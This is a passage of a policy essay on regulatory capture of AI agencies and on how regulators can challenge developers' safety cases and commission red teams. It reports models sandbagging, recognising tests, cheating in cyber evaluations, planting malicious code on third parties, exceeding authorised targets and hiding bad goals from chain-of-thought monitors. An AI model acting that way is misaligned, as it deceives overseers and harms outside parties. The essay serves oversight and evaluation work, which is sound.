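Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too readily. They ask anyone who makes the charge to show three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

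Much of the famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter.

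The first requirement is difficult because people disagree about the public interest. Engstrom (2013) observes that any claim of capture depends on how the public interest is understood, and Kwak faces this problem when discussing bank deregulation. Supporters of deregulation had plausible arguments at the time, including that it would make credit cheaper, and a later crash does not prove the original decision unreasonable. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the statute's aims as a working measure. This is easier in the EU, where the AI Act names the risks that developers must address. The UK has no such statute, so critics of a lenient decision there have little to measure it against.

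Requiring intent excludes some of what Wagner describes. That is sensible when deciding whether to accuse a company of wrongdoing. But an agency that receives more paper than it can review has the same problem whether or not the companies intended it, and it can limit the length of submissions without proving intent.

### One approval with three explanations

In the earlier example, a developer claims its model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and cites a low score on a test of laboratory knowledge. Suppose the agency accepts the report within two weeks without asking for a trial with real novices. Six months later, university researchers find that the model is good at helping novices work out why an experiment failed.

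The agency may have been captured. A reviewer drafted a request for a novice trial, and a senior official deleted it after a call from the developer's head of policy. The same thing had happened with two earlier reports.

Or perhaps the agency's reviewers did not notice that the test left out practical troubleshooting, because none of them had worked in a laboratory.

The agency may also have judged correctly. The reviewers knew the test was weak, but they had confidential evidence that the model's safeguards blocked the relevant requests. The university researchers had used a version with the safeguards removed, which the developer never released.

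| Evidence | Captured | Could not tell | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's internal drafts | An objection that someone removed without a technical reason | No objection | An objection, with a technical reason for dropping it |
| The developer's messages to the agency | Pressure to drop the objection | Routine contact | Routine contact |
| Independent experts who read the same file | They would have asked for more | They would have asked for more | They would have accepted the report |
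| The agency's response when someone explains the flaw | It avoids acting | It reopens the case | It shows that it had already considered the flaw |

Outsiders rarely see the drafts or messages without a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a freedom of information request. But anyone can send the agency a clear explanation of the flaw and see what it does. If the agency still does nothing, a critic should check whether it has the legal power to act before suspecting capture.

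A series of decisions is stronger evidence of capture than a single one, but it can also mislead. Suppose an honest agency cannot judge close cases and is as likely to err against developers as in their favour. The chance that ten close cases in a row would go the developers' way is about one in a thousand, so such a record would be suspicious. In the EU, however, a developer may release its model unless the European Commission finds grounds to act. An official there who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will let it through every time, so ignorance alone would produce a record that favours developers in every close case.

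A regulator's decision may have more than one explanation. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that officials seem to have worked out this basis for approval with Biogen, even though the FDA's outside advisers were told otherwise. The paper accepts that this fits the usual story of capture, but argues that capture gives an incomplete picture of the FDA's relationship with the industry.

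### Hiring from the industry

An agency that lacks expertise is easier to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people who know more. In AI, those people often work for the dominant companies. An official who cannot check a company's advice will tend to accept its assumptions along with its facts.

Hiring people from the industry makes a regulator less dependent on developers for expertise. A former evaluator at an AI company knows which tests developers normally run and can spot a result that is missing from a report. But the same person may have friends at the company, share its outlook or hope to return. *Rethinking revolving door research*, a 2026 review of studies of movement between government and business, finds benefits for both sides as well as a risk that companies will gain undue influence.

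In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn and other public sources to trace 55 FDA medical reviewers who had worked on cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad could not establish what eight of the others did after leaving the US health department, HealthDay reports.

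The study covered a small group in one specialty, and cancer specialists who know how to develop drugs have few other employers. It counted jobs and did not test whether the reviewers who later joined companies had been more lenient. Prasad told Time that he doubted there was overt collusion, but worried that reviewers would be less likely to take a firm stand if they expected to work for the industry.

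Studies linking officials' decisions to their later jobs have found different effects in different agencies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for firms that defend companies had, on the whole, enforced the law more aggressively. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning difficult cases, whereas examiners may do better by pleasing applicants. An AI agency could try to give its reviewers the lawyers' incentive by publishing their objections under their names, so that they benefit from a reputation for finding flaws.

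Restrictions on departing staff also help, but they can be narrow. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights "critical loophole" in the revolving door* describes emails in which FDA ethics staff told two officials leaving for Moderna that they could still influence the agency indirectly. Both officials had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals.

### AI companies and the people who check them

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in government, academia and civil society in early 2024 about the industry's influence on American policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers consider and which solutions seem normal, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management, such as withholding details of how a company trained its model, in 9. Only one interview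 mentioned flooding officials with information, the problem Wagner describes, so it seemed less pressing in AI than a shortage of facts.

Agenda-setting matters for safety submissions because developers often choose the measures that reviewers use to judge them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have better statistics and can produce more. An official can avoid that disadvantage by first asking whether a company's statistic measures the danger.

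Most interviewees did not think US AI policy had already been captured. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union began enforcing any rules on these models, so they are better evidence of lobbying over new laws than of pressure on individual reviews.

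The British and American government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so a developer that dislikes a harsh report could refuse access next time. That possibility might lead a cautious institute to soften its wording or keep the worst findings private, even if its staff are highly expert and nobody has threatened them or offered them anything. A legal right of access would remove most of this pressure. Until it has that right, an institute can publish a list of the access it requested and the access it received, so that refusals are visible.

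The pool of experts is also small. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on California's law by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, discloses where some contributors have since moved. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic. He also contributed a chapter to Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture. Another writer works for the California office that receives developers' reports, and two have joined Coefficient Giving, a funder. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this suggests that anyone behaved improperly, but a government that excluded everyone with ties to a developer, or to an organisation whose staff often join one, would have few experts left to hire.

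### Control by politicians

Elected leaders can also influence an agency's findings, and their interests may differ from the industry's. The US government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, raised this concern in 2026. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In April the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, and removed him within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to go in another direction. The White House may have worried about a conflict of interest. But the administration was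 also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials at the centre would report to two White House officials. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had asked why, according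 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

On the public evidence, this change does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A president is entitled to direct federal agencies, and defenders of the change told the Associated Press that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. Showing capture would require evidence that AI companies sought the new arrangement and that it softened the centre's findings. OpenAI had in fact asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

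But political control can damage a review as badly as capture. Officials might play down dangers in a favoured company's model, or exaggerate them in a model from a company that has angered the president. In June, President Trump discussed the government taking stakes in AI firms, which would give it a financial interest in the models it tests. Because the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders cannot check whether its treatment of different companies has changed.

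### Strict rules as a barrier to rivals

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that the rules are a form of capture, because large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot. If a safety case costs $5 million to prepare, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the case, while a company with $10 million would spend half. The staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues suggested that large developers may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

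Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, makes a broader case against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He warns that AI companies could capture such a body, and that established groups whose interests AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, might use it to hold the technology back. Carpenter and Moss also accept that interests outside the regulated industry can capture an agency.

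A rule that benefits large companies is not proof that they captured the regulator, because almost every regulation benefits someone. Carpenter and Moss write that industries can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules. They call this corrosive capture and consider it the more common worry of recent decades. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed using rules to affect competition, and one of them doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when training a leading model already costs billions of dollars.

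Companies also have a reason to allege capture when they oppose a rule, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some who do. It is better to examine each provision separately and ask who pushed for it, whom it burdens and whether it makes anyone safer. The most demanding duties in the EU and California fall on developers of the most advanced models or on the largest developers, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to hold back start-ups. Suspicion of capture would be more reasonable if a law required every developer to buy a certificate from a body that the largest companies controlled.

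## Challenging the written safety argument

An agency that resists industry influence still has to find the weak points in a developer's submission. This is easier when it is a safety case, because the developer must write out each step of its reasoning. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have challenged such documents for decades, and many of their methods require no knowledge of AI.

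### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases have three parts: claims, arguments and evidence. The developer starts with a broad claim that the system is safe and splits it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test result. The arguments are the reasons why the smaller claims, if true, make the larger one true, and why a particular result supports a particular claim. These reasons are easy to leave out because they seem obvious to the person who wrote the case, so they are a good place for a reviewer to start.

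Suppose a company wants to sell an AI coding assistant and argues as follows:

1. Main claim: the assistant cannot break into a company's computer network.
2. Argument: a break-in has two stages, getting onto one machine and moving from there to others, and the assistant cannot manage the second.
3. Evidence: in 50 attempts on a practice network, the assistant never reached a second machine.

The reviewer first establishes which decision the argument supports and what the argument covers. If the decision is whether to sell to the public, "the assistant" has to include any tools that customers connect to it, and "a company" has to include a dental practice with no security staff, even though the tests may have covered neither.

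The reviewer writes their own list of dangers before reading the developer's, so as not to copy its gaps. A criminal might use the assistant for the first stage and carry out the second themselves. A careless customer might give the assistant an administrator's password, so it would not need to break in. In both cases the harm occurs even though the assistant failed every test, so both are defeaters for the argument in step 2.

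The reviewer then looks for defeaters in the rest of the case. Some would show that a claim is false, such as a report that the assistant moved between machines in someone else's test. Others would only remove a reason for believing the claim, for example if the testers allowed only ten minutes for each attempt, or if the assistant may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

To judge how strongly the result supports each claim, the reviewer compares how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. An assistant that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts on the practice network would still fail all 50 about 8 per cent of the time. An assistant that can never succeed there is about 13 times as likely to fail them all, so the result is good evidence about the practice network. But suppose that network is much better defended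 than most real ones, and an assistant that could break into ordinary companies would have a 60 per cent chance of failing all 50 attempts. The result is then less than twice as likely for a harmless assistant as for a dangerous one, so it hardly supports the main claim.

Finally, the reviewer combines the strongest doubts into a counter-case. The developer tested the assistant only without human help, but the public includes criminals who can do the second stage themselves. The developer therefore has not shown that selling the assistant won't lead to break-ins. It can respond by testing the assistant with a human partner or by making a narrower claim. The reviewer needed very little knowledge of computer security to get this far.

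### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the case did not justify using the model.

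Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

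Google DeepMind argues that a model with bad goals could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use that knowledge. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

The reviewers could not tell what decision the case was for. Google DeepMind had cited it in the model's public documentation, but may have intended it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, which made their findings harsher, since few research papers would meet those standards. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and praised the company for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly.

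The safety case's main claim was that the model could not cause "severe harm", but it did not define the term. The reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers' own description of the system listed 11 components, including its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors, but Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

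Their own list of hazards included several that required no scheming. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and a colleague might then approve a harmless-looking change that brings down Google's cloud services. A model could also weaken the monitoring software it helps to write, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later.

Two reviewers then went through the argument step by step, each taking one half and afterwards criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. The company had concluded that its case still held, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. An official with no technical training could begin by asking why each limitation a developer admits does not change the conclusion.

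One of the other ten concerned a claim that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

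Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, so they do not show that a deliberate saboteur could escape notice. But the CrowdStrike incident still refutes the claim as Google DeepMind worded it.

The test results were weaker evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness posed essentially the same problem, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They considered only two of the five stealth tests informative, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get past an automated monitor. Two others were weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim.

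Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claims that, on these tests, the model did not robustly show stealth at the level of top humans or reliably show situational awareness. The results only weakly supported the broad claims that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. The reviewers did not put numbers on these judgements because the estimates would have been too subjective. The two who weighed the results found that doing so helped them think but that the output was not directly useful, so an agency short of time could reasonably leave this step until last.

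The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. The first is that the tests cannot support the claim, because they are narrow and the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They add that safety engineers typically want failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by observing behaviour alone. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. By that standard no developer could justify releasing a frontier model on test results, so an agency that accepts the argument must either demand other kinds of evidence or decide how much more risk it will tolerate.

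The second counter-case is about human oversight. Google DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to check. Reviewers may also trust them too much.

The third is that Google DeepMind tested the product but offered no assurance about the organisation behind it. Customers and staff may use a later version than the one the company tested. The model might tamper with the software that tests it, or managers might relax oversight to save money.

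### Which findings needed AI expertise

| Finding | What a reviewer needed to know |
|---|---|
| The case did not state its purpose or define severe harm | How to read carefully |
| It did not describe the whole system or the people supervising it | Safety engineering |
| It did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable | Safety engineering |
| Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe harm | Past accidents |
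| Nine of the 11 awareness tests were nearly the same | Some software |
| A model may fail a stealth test because it plans badly | Machine learning |
| Instructions, memory and tools may supply awareness that the model lacks | Machine learning |
| The model may have underperformed on purpose | Machine learning, although Google DeepMind had raised it |

The findings in the upper half of the table would have justified sending the case back. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, before their structured analysis, although those with more experience of AI and safety noticed more. They write that if they had worked closely with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case at that stage and asked for the missing material. An agency with the legal power to demand information could do the same and save most of the four person-months.

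But nobody has tested whether a team without machine-learning specialists would find the same gaps. The objections that are easier to raise are also easier for a developer to answer. Once the developer has added definitions, a system diagram and a list of accepted risks, the remaining doubts are mostly about whether the tests measure the right thing. Those doubts bear most directly on whether the model is dangerous.

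### What METR learned from private access

METR has had much more access to Anthropic's evidence than these reviewers had to Google DeepMind's. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on bad goals of their own. METR read the unredacted report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

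One assumption was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. A model penalised in training for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

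METR has published the checklist but not the answers. A regulator with a right to demand information could send the same questions to any developer. METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees said, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might hide bad goals by habit, without any written reasoning for a monitor to catch. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, 3 significant and 9 minor ones remained.

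METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version had little effect on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions were more useful. In one answer, the company disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

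METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise some of the test scenarios as artificial, and it had seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. Anthropic revised the report, which resolved two significant and six minor objections, but METR still rated that claim as uncertain in its second review.

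METR also criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. Five of the 16 employees surveyed first answered that the model, with better software around it, could likely replace an entry-level researcher within three months or already could. Anthropic contacted the five to discuss their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this.

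METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, reports two more problems. One of the five people never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. The most reassuring answer on the form was a chance of "<50%", so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

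Anyone who designs opinion polls could have found these flaws. The five changed answers were in the model's public system card, but METR needed private access to see the form and learn about the missing answer.

METR judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. The March review also relied partly on several weeks of public use. A regulator deciding before release has no record of public use, and on the written evidence alone it might have to reach a less favourable conclusion than METR did.

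Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews. It did not, and its only redaction was to have METR reword one minor point in March. METR was free to say that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published, but they would not have known what was in it.

Access has since increased. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company on a more important point. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

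Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's latest conclusions. In METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list, in general terms, which evidence it could and could not discuss. Unless a regulator saw the redacted evidence itself, it would have to rely on METR's judgement much as it would otherwise rely on Anthropic's.

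### The Nimrod

Critics of safety cases often cite a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had approved it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many there were. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

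Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming safety. An official with no engineering knowledge can apply one of his lessons by asking how many hazards are still open and who has read the supporting reports.

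The inquiry is also a warning about relying on past experience. A long record without accidents is evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence about hazards that arise only in unusual conditions. Weeks or months of public use may reveal little about how an AI model would behave in a rare situation its developer never tested.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that when a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, the task biases them to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did. A reviewer with that aim is biased too, since anyone can keep finding doubts about a complex system. Someone other than the reviewer should therefore make the decision, as with the paid advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

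### Risks that adapt

Engineers developed safety cases mainly for machines that wear out and people who make mistakes, but an attacker looks for failures that the designers did not expect. Suppose an AI service has two filters, and each misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, one in 10,000 gets through both. But an attacker who finds a wording that defeats the first filter will try it on the second. If such wordings also defeat the second filter half the time, one request in 200 gets through both, and the attacker can reuse the wordings that worked.

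A model that recognises tests is an even greater problem, because it can behave better when it is being tested, which physical equipment such as a fuel pipe cannot do. Safety case methods still apply, but the reviewer has to use them differently. The list of hazards should include people who are trying to cause harm, and the reviewer should ask for evidence that one trick cannot defeat several safeguards at once. Barrett and colleagues also treat the testing software as something a model might attack. These methods do not show how likely a new kind of attack is, and an agency should be suspicious of a safety case that gives a precise figure for it.

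### Making doubts and understanding visible

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, the method that the DeepMind reviewers used, in 2021. It addresses Leveson's complaint by requiring a safety case to include the doubts about it. Whoever writes the case must justify every link in the argument and record its defeaters, continuing until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. If they cannot remove a doubt, they must assess the risk it leaves, and someone must openly accept that risk. Under these rules, BAE Systems could not have presented the Nimrod case as finished while so many hazards were still open.

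There is still little evidence that Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods for AI. Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, helped write the DeepMind review that tested it, and no second team reviewed the same case in a different way.

A complete list of doubts is no use if the person who signs the decision does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and use AI to write their documents. A well-organised safety case used to be a sign that its authors understood the system, but an AI can now produce one that nobody understands.

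One proposal is for decision-makers to write a statement arguing that they understand enough to decide. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, decision-makers have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

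Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. They found that using the method led them to improve the safety argument and the system as well as the decision. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. An agency could start with a simple version by asking officials, before they approve a submission, to name a result that would have changed their minds.

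## Testing the model with a red team

A reviewer who reads a safety case sees only the tests the developer chose to run and report. A red team can run different tests, and sometimes the results contradict the developer's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

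AISI tested the same two models on cybersecurity challenges in 100 simulated settings. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code on unrelated third parties in 32 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be accurate, because the tests differed. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might have behaved better on a real network. But an official who read only the announcement would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

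### How to commission a challenge

An agency can commission a red team even if nobody on its staff could carry out the tests. In the earlier example, a company wants to sell an AI coding assistant and claims that the assistant cannot get from one machine on a network to another.

The agency starts by choosing a claim that the developer's conclusion depends on. The claim in this case qualifies because the company offers no other reason why the assistant could not complete a break-in. An agency that can make only one challenge should pick a claim that the conclusion depends on but that has little evidence behind it. A review of the written argument will usually have found one.

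Before any testing, the agency writes down what would refute the claim. Here it might be a single run in which the assistant reaches a second machine, without human help, on any of three practice networks. If the agency waits, the company can object that a successful run doesn't count, and a red team that has found nothing can loosen its definition of success until something fits. The company should see the criterion but not the networks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer who knows the tests can change how a model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

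The agency then decides what access the red team gets and how long it has to test. The team needs the version the company plans to sell, the tools customers could connect to it, and a connection fast enough for hundreds of runs. It also needs a realistic computing budget, because AISI has found that raising the usual cap on computing power changes which tasks an agent can solve. A month of attempts on a small budget may reveal little about what a criminal with a large one could do.

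If the assistant reaches a second machine, the company gets the full record and a deadline for responding. The company might show that the testers had left a password where the assistant could find it. If it instead fixes the problem, the red team should test again on new networks, since the fix may work only on the old ones.

Finally, the agency publishes the claim, the criterion, the access it requested and received, the number of runs and the result. It leaves out details that would help an attacker and states whether anything it left out affected the conclusion.

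The agency can draw on existing guidance instead of inventing its own test methods. An international network of government AI institutes, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Access and the claims it can test

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Each allows a red team to test different claims.

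| Access | What the testers get | Examples of claims they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to whatever they send it | The product refuses dangerous requests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | A filter catches what the developer says it catches |
| White-box | The weights, all internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | The model lacks an ability and is not just hiding it |
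| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | The developer reported all its tests |

Black-box testers have to know whether the safeguards are on. When they test the claim that a product will not help an attacker, they need the safeguards that customers will have. If the claim is that the model could not help an attacker, the safeguards have to be off, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

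An official can also ask how the developer scored refusals in its own tests. Counting them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI counts them as successes when it estimates the most that GPT-6 Astra might be able to do, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

An agency's contract should list exactly what its testers need to do rather than rely on the names of access levels, which are used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues treat retraining a model as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access* classes it as grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, found no agreed vocabulary and large differences in access between companies and countries.

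Developers worry that outsiders with deep access will leak or steal a model. One answer is "de facto white-box" access, Casper and colleagues' term for letting testers run any procedure on the model without being able to copy its weights. Most outside testers get much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access is often limited to black-box access and depends on the developer's discretion.

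*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system. The paper also describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That was a reasonable assumption for simpler systems, but it fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### What successes and failures prove

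If the coding assistant reaches a second machine once, the claim that it cannot do so is false. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. The red team still has to read the record of the run to make sure the success was real. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

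A single success does not refute a claim about frequency. If the company had claimed only that the assistant succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, one success in 300 runs would be consistent with that. The agency needs to know which claim it is testing before it decides how many runs to buy.

A red team's failure to produce a harmful result proves much less than a success. Suppose that 300 independent trials of a model produce no harmful result. If the true rate of harmful results is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n trials with no harmful result the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

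A rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 harmful results in a million similar uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a harmful result.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty repeats of ten tasks do not count as 300 trials, since a model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. And the limit applies only to uses like those tested. A limit based on 300 safe answers to English requests does not cover requests in Welsh, or an agent that works unsupervised for a week.

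Testers can learn more from a test if they find out why the model acted as it did. In AISI's simulated challenges, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in only 1 per cent of runs. Despite these similar scores, their written reasoning was very different. When Opus 5 did not attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Järviniemi and colleagues could make this comparison because they had the models' full reasoning, which a tester with only the final answers would not see.

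### AISI's July 2026 incident

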